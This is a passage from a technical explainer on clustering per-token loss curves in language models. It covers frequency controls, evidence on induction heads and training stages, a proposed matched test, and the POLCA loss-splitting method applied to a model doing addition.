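Most of the measures take little computation. The n-gram probabilities should ideally come from the model's own training text, but Michaelov and colleagues got almost the same fit with a different large corpus. When a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, they use the last four words and multiply the result by 0.4, repeating this if necessary. This avoids probabilities of zero, which have no logarithm.

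Measuring how much context each token needs takes more computation, because the model has to predict the token again from only the previous 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 tokens. For a million tokens, that means processing at most 127 million tokens at one checkpoint. This adds less than 5% to the roughly 2.8 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues processed to record the loss curves of one run.

The prediction in step 2 needs a baseline. If the largest cluster contains 30% of the tokens, always guessing that cluster is right 30% of the time. If the measures predict the cluster correctly for 90% of tokens, the clustering mostly reflects those measures. If they predict it correctly for only 45%, the part they don't explain could be either structure or noise. A second run can help distinguish the two, by predicting each token's cluster in that run first from the measures alone and then from the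 measures plus its cluster in the first run. If adding the first run's cluster doesn't improve the prediction, the unexplained part was probably noise.

Subtracting the predicted curve can create shapes that the original curves don't have. Take tokens A, B and C from the first section, whose losses drop around steps 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000, and suppose the measures are the same for all three. The best prediction for each is then their average curve. Token C's loss minus this average climbs from 0 to 3.3 bits at step 6,000 and falls back to about zero by step 9,000. This difference looks like a recovered rise, although C's loss never rose. It is therefore important to plot the original curves of any cluster found this way.

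### A worked example of matching

Suppose that out of 1,000 tokens, 400 are frequent words and 600 are rare. 300 of the frequent tokens and 120 of the rare ones repeat earlier text in the same passage. A clustering algorithm puts 80% of the frequent tokens and 10% of the rare ones into one cluster, regardless of whether they are repeats.

| | Tokens | Repeats | Tokens in cluster | Repeats in cluster | Share of repeats in cluster | Share of repeats outside |
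|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 400 | 300 | 320 | 240 | 75% | 75% |
| Rare | 600 | 120 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 380 | 252 | 66% | 27% |

In the cluster, 66% of the tokens are repeats, compared with 27% outside it. The whole difference arises because the cluster contains mostly frequent words, which are repeated more often. Among frequent tokens, repeats are exactly as common inside the cluster as outside, and the same is true among rare tokens. Someone reading through the cluster might well conclude from the repetition that these tokens depend on induction heads, but the difference in repeat rates doesn't support that conclusion.

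A cluster with the same 320 frequent and 60 rare tokens could also contain information about repetition beyond frequency. Suppose it instead contains 270 of the 300 frequent repeats, 50 of the other 100 frequent tokens, 30 of the 120 rare repeats and 30 of the other 480 rare tokens. Then 300 of its 380 tokens are repeats, whereas we would expect 252 from frequency alone. Repeats make up 84% of the frequent tokens inside the cluster and 38% of those outside it. Among rare tokens, the shares are 50% and 17%.

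To find out whether an excess like 48 tokens could be due to chance, one can repeatedly shuffle the cluster labels among the tokens within each frequency group and count the repeats in the shuffled cluster each time. The test is safer with only one token from each text sequence.

Two groups are too few in practice. The "frequent" group might contain both "the" and a word 100 times rarer, and that difference in frequency could create a false link. Narrower groups reduce the problem, but each contains fewer tokens. Dividing each of four measures into ten levels makes 10,000 groups, which would contain an average of 100 tokens each with a million tokens, but only one each with a sample of 10,000.

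The best way to control for frequency is often to compare different occurrences of the same word, since their frequency is identical. If repeated occurrences of many different words fall in one cluster and first occurrences of the same words fall in others, frequency can't explain the split. N-gram probability still could, so it needs to be matched too.

### When the controls remove too much

Frequency may affect the loss by determining when a mechanism forms. If so, comparing only equally frequent tokens removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

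The best evidence that frequency can work this way comes from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (a different group from Chang and colleagues). They studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France occurs about three times as often in the training text, so a model that picks the more frequent name will get this question wrong.

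They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of sentences that state correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, they tested how well three things predict the model's choice: which name it had seen more often so far, which name came first in the question, and which country is actually larger. When correct comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, the models first favoured the more frequent name, most strongly around step 200. They then favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly chose the larger country.

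Chan and colleagues then changed the training text so that all countries occurred about equally often. The first phase became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner and relied on it more. If that comparison depends on a mechanism inside the network, then the frequency of country names affected when the mechanism formed, and removing all effects of frequency would remove some information about that timing.

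The first phase raises a further problem, because some part of the network must carry out the rule of choosing the more frequent name. If a cluster contained the answers that this rule gets right, frequency would explain the cluster very well, but the cluster would still correspond to a mechanism. The same applies to n-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues cite work that found circuits in the Pythia models for predicting a token from the one before it. Tokens that depend on such a circuit should have high 2-gram probabilities, so matching on 2-gram probability would hide what they have in common.

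The entity-comparison results are limited evidence about loss curves because Chan and colleagues recorded which answer a model preferred, not its loss. They also didn't identify the mechanism behind any of the phases. To make the countries equally common, they had to select different passages, which also changed the topics in the training text. They found the same order of phases in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they couldn't change those models' training text, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

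Frequency can affect both when a mechanism forms and how much it lowers the loss on a particular token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that two models formed a simple internal representation of a fact only when its subject and object had occurred together often enough in training. It also cites evidence that induction heads copy rare tokens less well, even though they apply the same rule to every token.

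A token's frequency and n-gram probability come from the training text, so a mechanism in the model can't change them. Final loss and the context needed to predict the token depend on what the model has learned, so controlling for them can also remove differences the mechanism caused. Suppose an induction head lowers the final loss on 500 repeated names to 1 bit, while 500 names that appear for the first time stay at 8 bits. If the researcher compares only names with equal final loss, every matched group contains either repeated names or new ones, never both. To make a comparison, the researcher would need to add other tokens that also have a final loss of 1 bit but are easy for a different reason.

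The same can happen with frequency. If every token that depends on a mechanism is a rare technical term, and the cluster contains nearly all the rare technical terms, no matched group will contain enough tokens of both kinds. The data then can't separate the two explanations, so it would be a mistake to report that the cluster reflects only frequency. A researcher should state how many tokens had a usable match and give the results with and without the controls that depend on the model.

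A new training run could separate the frequency of a word from the frequency of the situation in which a mechanism helps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures repetition by the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence and by how often such a token is followed by the same token as the first time. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four have the same continuation as before, the values are 0.4 and 0.5. One could train a model on text in which repeats have the same continuation less often but every word is as common as before. If a cluster depends on induction heads, its loss should drop later in that run, for common and rare words alike. If word frequency alone determines the timing, the drop should stay where it was.

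## Testing the method on a known mechanism, the induction head

Induction heads are a good test case because researchers already know roughly when they form and which tokens they should help predict. If clustering loss curves can't pick out those tokens, it probably can't find mechanisms that nobody has described. Success would be weaker evidence that it can, since few mechanisms change the loss on so many tokens at once.

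### The evidence for the induction bump

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers. To measure how much a model benefits from a long text, they defined an in-context learning score:

in-context learning score = average loss on the 500th token − average loss on the 50th token

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. Before the bump, the two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards, they differed by about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

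They also tested every attention head on a string of random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy. Some heads' scores rose abruptly during the same period of training in which in-context learning improved.

Correlation doesn't establish causation, so the more useful evidence comes from models in which induction heads can't form or form more easily. One-layer models, which lack the earlier layer an induction head needs, had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

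Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to remove this obstacle. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. In the modified models, each key is a mixture:

new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

Each head learns its own *s*, between 0 and 1. If *s* is close to 0, the position of "sat" in "The cat sat" carries the key of "cat", so a single layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

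The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from the small models, at many checkpoints, more than 50,000 times. In the models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They didn't run these removals on the large models, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time.

Each model was trained only once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the text in the same order. The small models' learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their bump at 1 to 3 billion. However, the bump also appeared with a second dataset, and the one-layer models had no bump despite the same learning-rate schedule, so an accident of the text or the learning rate is unlikely to explain it. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms needing two layers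 could have formed at the same time, which is harder to rule out.

### Placing checkpoints in a space of tokens

Olsson and colleagues also recorded the loss on each of 10,000 tokens, but they did not cluster the tokens. They treated each checkpoint as a point whose 10,000 coordinates were these losses, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the checkpoints varied most. Plotting the checkpoints along these two directions shows a model's training as a path.

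With only two tokens, no reduction is necessary. Suppose the losses at five checkpoints are as follows.

| Checkpoint | Loss on a common word | Loss on a repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

With the common word's loss on the horizontal axis, the path runs left until checkpoint 3, then turns straight down. The turn shows that different tokens have started to improve. Clustering uses the same ten numbers but compares the columns, which are the two loss curves.

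The paths of all the models turned sharply during the bump, except those of the one-layer models. A turn alone is weak evidence, though, because principal component analysis produces curved paths with turning points even from a random walk, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They also found that the sharp corner at the bump becomes a rounded bend with more checkpoints. The match in timing across models is more convincing than the shape of the path.

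Principal component analysis has an advantage over clustering here because it can capture both effects of a new mechanism in a single component. Tokens whose losses rise during the bump get weights of the opposite sign from tokens whose losses fall, whereas clustering by correlation would put these tokens in separate clusters. The disadvantage is that principal component analysis doesn't produce groups. A token can have a moderate weight on several components, so the researcher still has to decide which tokens belong together.

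The small models would be well suited to clustering because each has 200 checkpoints, about 40 of them between 1 and 3 billion training tokens. The large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each saved at twice the step count of the one before. Most of the large models have only one checkpoint in the main window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so clustering could not separate induction from anything else learned around then.

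### Which tokens improve and which get worse

The changes on "leys" and "Potter" are typical of the *Harry Potter* passage, where most of the changes during the bump involve repeated text. Olsson and colleagues call this passage anecdotal and offer a more systematic comparison based on the 10,000 tokens.

They first compute how the loss on each token changes across the bump, then how it changes when they remove one attention head. If the head caused the changes at the bump, removing it should reverse them. The table illustrates this for three tokens with invented numbers, in bits.

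| Token | Change across the bump | Change when the head is removed |
|---|---|---|
| "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys" | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| "Potter" after "Mrs" | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| An ordinary "the" | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Dividing the first column by its length, √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, leaves only its direction. Multiplying each resulting entry by the matching entry in the second column and adding the products gives −2.6. The negative number means that removing the head partly undoes the bump. Olsson and colleagues found negative values for induction heads.

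This is good evidence that induction heads caused many of the changes, including some of the rises. But it doesn't show how many of the changed tokens depend on induction heads, because a few tokens with large changes can dominate the total. Removing a head in one six-layer model had a similar effect, even though it wasn't an induction head and only developed in the second half of training, so a different mechanism can affect some of the same tokens.

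### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of the same work, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, rather than individual tokens or a list of skills. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. They estimated it at each checkpoint, placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads within each stage.

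| Stage | Training steps | Fall in average loss (nats) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | 2.33 | Predicts from the current token |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 1.22 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.18 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 0.40 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 0.34 | No significant change found |

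The average loss hardly distinguishes the middle stages. It falls at a mean rate of 0.43 nats per doubling of the training steps in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4. A plot of the average loss against the logarithm of the step would be nearly straight from the learning of common sequences to the formation of induction heads.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained from different seeds. The exact boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing, but the order of the stages seems reliable for this architecture and dataset.

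They also marked the tokens whose loss changed most in sample texts. In LM1, the model improved on the second halves of words, such as "ll" after "te". In LM2, it improved on longer words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on". Across LM3 and LM4, it improved on "D/urs/ley" after the name's first appearance.

These examples suggest three groups that clustering might find. However, Hoogland and colleagues used a different text for each period, so the examples don't show what happened to the "Linux" tokens in LM4 or the "Dursley" tokens in LM2. They also marked changes in the model's raw score for the correct token, which can rise without lowering the loss if the scores of competing tokens rise too.

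The two kinds of attention head in the induction circuit began to connect in LM2, before the connection was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. The heads that attend to the previous token began to specialise in LM3, before the induction heads that depend on them. A cluster of tokens whose loss drops in LM4 would therefore not show when the circuit began to form.

### The closest results to a recovered induction cluster

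A brief search found no study that clusters tokens by their loss curves and recovers a group of induction tokens. The closest result is in the earlier version of the stage study, where Hoogland and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the model's outputs at successive checkpoints and looked for points that the training path briefly circled. They found two such points and examined the tokens with the most extreme values at each.

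At the first point, around step 7,000, many of the highest values were at positions where the next token starts a new word. At the second, around step 17,700, many of the extreme values were at positions where a pair of tokens was about to repeat. In one example, "Europa" appears in the text, and the "p" of a second "Europa" comes 56 tokens later.

This is encouraging because the analysis used no labels for repetition. But the analysis selected the extremes at only one point in the training path, so it doesn't show that the repeated tokens have similar loss curves or would form their own cluster. Hoogland and colleagues also already knew about induction heads and recognised the pattern. The later version of the paper uses only the local learning coefficient to find stages.

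Clustering training curves has worked better for attention heads than for tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up in which George Wang and his co-authors computed a version of the local learning coefficient for each head in a two-layer model. Heads of the same type, such as induction heads, had similar curves over training. This supports the idea that parts of a model with the same function develop alike. It doesn't show that the tokens those parts help predict can be identified from their losses, which also depend on everything else the model has learned.

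### A matched test

The test compares tokens that an induction head could predict with otherwise similar tokens that it couldn't. The first step is to label each token according to what came earlier in the text. The examples come from "The cat sat on the mat. The cat slept near a mat."

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct copy | The token before it occurred earlier, with the same continuation | The second "cat", after "The" |
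| Wrong copy | The token before it occurred earlier, but only with other continuations | "slept", after "cat" |
| Repeated elsewhere | The token occurred earlier, but the token before it did not | The second "mat", after "a" |
| New | Neither occurred earlier | "near", after "slept" |

The third label helps researchers distinguish induction from a general tendency to repeat words. One-layer models can also contain heads that simply make recent tokens more likely. Such a head would help predict the second "mat", but an induction head would not.

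The test then has five steps:

1. Train a two-layer model and a one-layer model on the same text in the same order, with the same learning-rate schedule and frequent checkpoints.
2. Use the prefix-matching scores of the two-layer model to find when its induction heads form. Choosing the window from the loss curves would favour whichever tokens happened to drop together.
3. Pair each correct copy with a token from the "repeated elsewhere" or "new" group that has similar frequency, n-gram probability, position in the text and loss before the bump.
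4. Compare the drops of the paired tokens across the bump, and repeat the comparison for the same tokens and steps in the one-layer model.
5. Cluster the loss curves without using the labels, and count how many correct copies and how many of their matched partners fall in each cluster.

The tokens being compared need to be matched by position because repetition is more common late in a text, where tokens are easier to predict anyway. The loss before the bump should be averaged over several checkpoints. Otherwise, noise at one checkpoint could look like a drop at the next.

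The next table shows idealised results in bits. The difference in the last column matters most because it removes whatever correct copies and their partners share.

| Explanation | Model | Drop in correct copies | Drop in matched tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Two layers | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Induction | One layer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Frequency | Two layers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
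| Frequency | One layer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

If a cluster tracks induction, it should contain many more correct copies than matched partners, and those copies should include both common and rare tokens. In the one-layer model, the same tokens should be spread over several clusters. If the cluster tracks frequency instead, correct copies and their partners should be about equally likely to be in it, and a similar cluster should appear in the one-layer model.

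The fourth step tests whether induction affects the losses at all, and the fifth tests whether clustering can detect it. If the drops differ clearly but no cluster matches the difference, that would mean the mechanism is present but the clustering failed to detect it. The researcher should then try another distance measure or denser checkpoints before using the method to search for unknown mechanisms.

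A drop of several bits per token is plausible. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew by at least 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) during the bump. If a tenth of the tokens accounted for all of that growth, their loss would have to fall by an average of 3.6 bits more at position 500 than at position 50.

A third model, with one layer and the modified keys, would make the test stronger. This model can form induction heads, so the difference between correct copies and their partners should reappear. If the difference did reappear, the missing second layer could not be the only reason the ordinary one-layer model did not show it.

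### Repeated tokens that are easy anyway

Many correct copies don't need an induction head. If "of the" occurs twice, the second "the" counts as a correct copy, but a model that has learned which words usually follow "of" already predicts it fairly well. The loss on that token will barely drop during the bump.

Matching prevents such tokens from creating a false difference, but they can still hide a real one. If the loss drops by 3 bits on half the correct copies, and by only 0.5 on the other half and on all the matched partners, the average difference is 1.25 bits instead of 2.5. The test is therefore worth repeating with only those tokens whose n-gram probability is below, say, 1%.

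Olsson and colleagues found that removing heads other than induction heads often increased in-context learning. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from the text so far or in the normal way, so losing the normal way makes the earlier text more useful. For such tokens, removing an induction head may have little effect even if the head contributes to the prediction.

### Copies that the labels miss

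Real induction heads do more than look for an exact match of one token. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention of an induction head in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attended to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the current token. This recovered about 65% of the loss increase caused by removing the head. Extending the rule to match the last two tokens as well recovered another 10%.

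The remaining quarter probably includes inexact matches. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies random strings and also helps translate, by attending to the English word whose translation should come next in the French sentence. The French word would count as "new" under the labels above, so an induction head could also lower the loss on some of the comparison tokens, which would make the measured difference smaller.

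*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests that "induction" may cover two mechanisms, with some heads copying tokens and others copying concepts. It measures both types of head across the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. If the two types form at different times, the tokens they help predict could end up in separate clusters. The labels in the matched test would mainly identify the token-copying type.

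### Wrong copies

A wrong copy raises the loss, as with "Mrs Potter". Suppose a model gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.1 after "Mrs" before the bump and 0.6 afterwards. If "Dursley" comes next, the loss falls by 2.6 bits. If another token comes next, the loss rises, because the total probability of all the other tokens has dropped from 0.9 to 0.4. If they all drop in the same proportion, the rise is 1.2 bits.

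With these numbers, copying lowers the average loss if the name is correct more than 31% of the time. A new induction head could therefore raise the loss on more tokens than it lowers and still improve the model. If a researcher labelled every token whose predecessor had occurred before and averaged the changes, the rises and drops would mostly cancel.

The wrong copies provide a second test if they are kept separate. Their losses should rise during the bump in the two-layer model, compared with matched tokens, but not in the one-layer model. Frequency or difficulty would not easily explain this result, since the matched tokens would be equally rare and equally hard before the bump. For tokens with several earlier continuations, only some of them correct, the drop in loss should be larger when a larger share of those continuations match.

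### Other changes at the same time

Other mechanisms may form during the induction bump. Barez and colleagues cite Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), who found that several attention heads specialise during the same stretch of training, including induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations. The one-layer comparison can't rule out another mechanism that also requires two layers. Removing the induction heads at a checkpoint just after the bump is a more specific test. Later checkpoints are less suitable because heads can change function. Barez and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who report that some induction heads turn into heads that represent the task shown in a series of examples.

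Induction may also emerge less abruptly than it appears to in the average. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effects produced a sharp change in the model. If different heads help with different tokens, the tokens' losses could drop at different times across the whole bump, and clustering might divide the tokens into several groups.

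The training text also affects the timing. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), also cited in the survey, found that the sudden appearance of attention focused on a few tokens depends on repetition in the training data. A window taken from one model may therefore be wrong for a model with the same architecture trained on different text. This is another reason to measure prefix matching in every run.

### N-gram learning just before the bump

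The start of the bump is hard to identify from losses alone because the model also learns n-grams in successive stages. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model, the stage in which the model learned common sequences ended at step 6,500, the same step at which the first part of the induction circuit began to specialise. The loss on a repeated phrase that is also common in the training text could fall in either stage.

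The one-layer model is a useful control because if a group of tokens improves equally in one-layer and two-layer models, induction heads are not needed to explain the improvement. Hoogland and colleagues found that their one-layer model started to improve on common sequences at step 900, the same checkpoint as their two-layer model. Their one-layer model also had a noticeable bump in its average loss, unlike those of Olsson and colleagues. A bump in the average loss is therefore not enough to identify induction, and researchers have to check the attention heads directly.

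Another mechanism can lower the loss on copied tokens before induction heads take over. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task that requires copying a label from earlier in the input. Heads in the first layer lowered the loss first, and it then fell suddenly when induction heads formed. By the end of training, removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

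In ordinary text, both mechanisms may continue to contribute. If the earlier drop is larger, it will probably determine the token's cluster. Starting the loss curves just before the induction heads form would make the later drop easier to see, but the researcher must first find out when the heads form.

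## Splitting the loss of tokens that depend on several skills

Clustering puts a token in only one group even if its loss drops twice, and the larger drop usually determines which. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to solve this by splitting each token's loss into parts, each reflecting the movement of the weights in one direction, and clustering each part separately. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra first tried this on arithmetic in *Loss in the Crowd* (2024). The full study (Kangaslahti et al., ICLR 2026) adds a model trained on Wikipedia.

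It is also the most direct test so far of clustering ordinary loss curves, because the researchers tried that first, on a task where they knew which skill each token requires.

### Addition with the exact loss

They trained a transformer with three layers and about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The answer is always written with four digits, so the correct output for 478 + 256 is 0734. Each digit is a token with two known properties: its position, and whether a 1 carries into it from the column to its right. In 0734, a 1 carries into the 3 and another into the 7.

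They recorded the exact loss (the ordinary loss before any splitting) on 5,000 digits from 1,250 problems, then clustered the curves with HDBSCAN, which can leave outliers unassigned. The two resulting clusters largely separated the digits by position. Neither isolated the carries, which made up at most 51.4% of a cluster.

That figure is close to the share expected by chance. If all digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits add up to 10 or more, so 45% of tens digits receive a carry. The other shares can be derived in the same way.

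| Digit in the answer | Pairs that produce a carry | Share with a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 499,500 of 1,000,000 | 49.95% |
| Hundreds | 4,950 of 10,000 | 49.5% |
| Tens | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Ones | none | 0% |

A cluster containing only hundreds digits would therefore have about 49.5% carries, even if the clustering had picked up nothing about carrying.

The assumption that all digits are equally likely seems safe. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), the source of the task, includes the example 106 + 071, so numbers can start with a zero. Even if they couldn't, the shares for the tens and hundreds would stay the same, because those shares depend only on the last two digits of each number.

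The poor result is weaker evidence against clustering exact losses than it seems. To predict a tens digit, the model has to check the ones digits whether or not there is a carry. Suppose it can add the two tens digits but can't yet tell whether there is a carry. Its best guess gives 45% probability to the higher answer and 55% to the lower one. The loss is then 0.80 nats on digits with a carry and 0.60 on digits without one, and both fall to zero once the model learns to check. In the hundreds place, the two losses would be 0.70 and 0.68. The curves are nearly identical because both kinds of digit depend on the same skill, so a cluster containing both would be a reasonable way to identify the tokens that use the carrying mechanism.

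Clustering exact losses also recovered known skills in *Skill-it!*, which includes a test on logic problems in which five variables form a chain. The first variable is 0 or 1, and each later one either copies or reverses the one before it, so a question about the fourth variable takes more steps than one about the second. The researchers trained a language model ten times, each time with a different random mixture of questions about the five variables, and recorded the loss on each of 500 test questions at 120 checkpoints per run. This gave 1,200 losses per question. k-means on these losses put 61% of the questions in the right group, compared with 38% for clustering the trained model's internal representations of the questions and about 20% for random guessing.

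Varying the mixture of questions across runs probably helped. In a run with few questions about the third variable, the loss on those questions should fall later than usual. Ten runs with different mixtures can therefore separate skills that a model would learn at the same time in a single run. However, the groups also differ in difficulty, so this test can't show that the clusters reflect anything other than difficulty.

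### How POLCA splits a loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues call their method POLCA, for Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It adapts loss change allocation (LCA), an older method that divides each change in loss among the individual weights. POLCA divides the change among directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights, such as raising one weight by 0.6 and lowering another by 0.8.

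For the addition model, the method works as follows:

1. Every 200 training steps, find the direction along which the slope of the average loss changes fastest. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones. This gives 50 directions.
2. For each token and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, compute how much of the change in loss comes from movement along each direction.
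3. Add up these changes over time. The running total is the token's projected loss along that direction.
4. Drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over the whole of training. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, separately for each direction.

The researchers choose directions of high curvature because these may mark boundaries between examples that need different predictions. Writing out this model's Hessian would take about 90 trillion entries, so they use an algorithm that needs only the Hessian's product with a vector.

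To a first approximation, the change in step 2 is

change in loss along *b* ≈ (*b* · gradient of the token's loss) × (*b* · movement of the weights)

where *b* is a direction of length 1. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. The table applies this to a hypothetical token that needs one skill early in training and another late, with losses in nats.

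| Interval | Slope along directions 1 and 2 | Movement along 1 and 2 | Change along 1 | Change along 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6, −2 | 0.5, 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Second | −2, −2 | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Third | −1, −5 | 0, 0.6 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The token's exact loss drops twice, but its projected loss drops only in the first interval along direction 1 and only in the third along direction 2. A researcher can therefore group the token with those that need the early skill when clustering along direction 1, and with those that need the late skill when clustering along direction 2. This is how POLCA handles polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills.

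The slope can change between two checkpoints, so Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, which roughly amounts to averaging the slopes at the two checkpoints. If the slope goes from −2 to −1 while the weights move by 0.5, the uncorrected estimate is −1.0 and the corrected one is −0.75. The derivation assumes that each token's loss has the same directions of high curvature as the average loss, which they say is unlikely. In practice, the correction hardly changes the curves.

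A drop in projected loss doesn't always mean a better prediction. If movement along direction 1 lowers a token's loss by 1 nat and movement along direction 2 raises it by 1, the model predicts the token no better than before, but clustering on direction 1 will still show a drop. Such cancelling may be large. For one direction in the addition model, the scale of the published plot runs down to −4 nats, but a model that guesses evenly among ten digits starts with a loss of only 2.3. If a curve comes near the bottom of that scale, other directions or approximation errors must offset much of the fall.

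POLCA also needs far more computation than recording exact losses. Computing a separate gradient for every token would be very slow. A faster way is to shift the weights slightly along a direction and measure how much each token's loss changes, which takes one extra pass over the text per direction. With 50 directions, this would take about 1,200 extra GPU hours per run for Chang and colleagues' million tokens, nearly three times as many as training the model. Using a tenth of their text sequences would reduce this to about 120 hours.

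### Carries in the split loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA with simpler ways of tracking the loss and with versions of POLCA that use other directions. In the table, purity is the share of digits in a cluster that have a carry. Recall is the share of all carries that the cluster contains, excluding outliers. Late drops are drops that come after the exact loss has levelled off.

| What they clustered | Highest purity | Recall of that cluster | Clusters with late drops |
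|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 52.4% | 95.8% | 0% |
| LCA on the 50 largest weights | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along each direction | 66.4% | 94.7% | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 94.8% | 76.7% | 30.7% |
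| POLCA | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |

They counted only clusters in which over 85% of the carries are in the tens or hundreds place. The thousands digit is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise, so a method could find carries in the thousands place just by separating the ones from the zeros.

A purity of 97.3% is far above the 45% to 49.5% expected by chance. The frequency of the correct token can't explain it, because when the input digits are equally likely, every value from 0 to 9 is equally common in the tens and hundreds places, whether or not there is a carry. In this respect, the addition task is a much cleaner test than ordinary text.

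The comparison with the exact loss favors POLCA because each method's score comes from its best cluster. The exact loss produced only two clusters, while POLCA produced three for each of the addition directions shown in the paper, so it may have had more than 100. Luck alone wouldn't explain POLCA's score. If 150 clusters of 150 digits each were random samples from the tens and hundreds places, the best would have only about 58% carries. But a method with more clusters can also pick up more of the real differences between digits, so a better comparison is with random directions, which had a similar number of clusters and reached 90.2%.

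Most of the gain in purity therefore comes from splitting the loss at all, not from choosing directions of high curvature. The reason may be that a direction can help some digits and harm others. If moving along a direction makes the model more likely to add 1 to a column, the loss falls on digits with a carry and rises on digits without one. Even a random direction may slightly favour one of the two answers.

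The fourth step of the method removes the digits whose projected loss rises, an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 per direction. If the loss fell on 440 of 450 carries but on only 15 of 550 other digits, 97% of the remaining digits would be carries before any clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how many carries remain after this step, so it is unclear how much the shape and timing of the curves contribute to purity. The result with squared slopes fits the explanation that removing these digits raises purity. Squaring erases the distinction between lowering and raising the loss, and purity was only 66.4% in that version.

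If this is right, the carry cluster is evidence that weight movements push the predictions of these digits in the same direction. That is useful information about how the model works, and exact losses don't contain it. It resembles what Michaud and colleagues measured when they grouped tokens by gradient. The cluster is weaker evidence that tokens whose losses drop at similar times share a mechanism, because the filter could find the carries without using timing.

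Small differences between the scores probably mean little. The curves with and without the curvature correction are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99987 (the published table seems to have this figure in the wrong column), but the correction still raises purity (from 94.8% to 97.3%) and the share of late drops (from 30.7% to 35.5%). Visiting the checkpoints in random order lowers purity by 12 percentage points, more than switching to random directions does. There's no good way to tell which of these differences are real without results from several runs.

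The reported scores are also best cases, because Kangaslahti and colleagues tried several ways of choosing directions and kept the one that worked best on this task, as they did with the clustering settings. One setting may also have put the exact loss at a disadvantage. HDBSCAN's neighbour count grew with the number of tokens, so it was 333 for the exact loss but about 176 for POLCA after the filter, which let POLCA find smaller groups. A fairer test would choose all the settings in advance and then look for borrowing in a model trained on subtraction.

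### Drops that the exact loss hides

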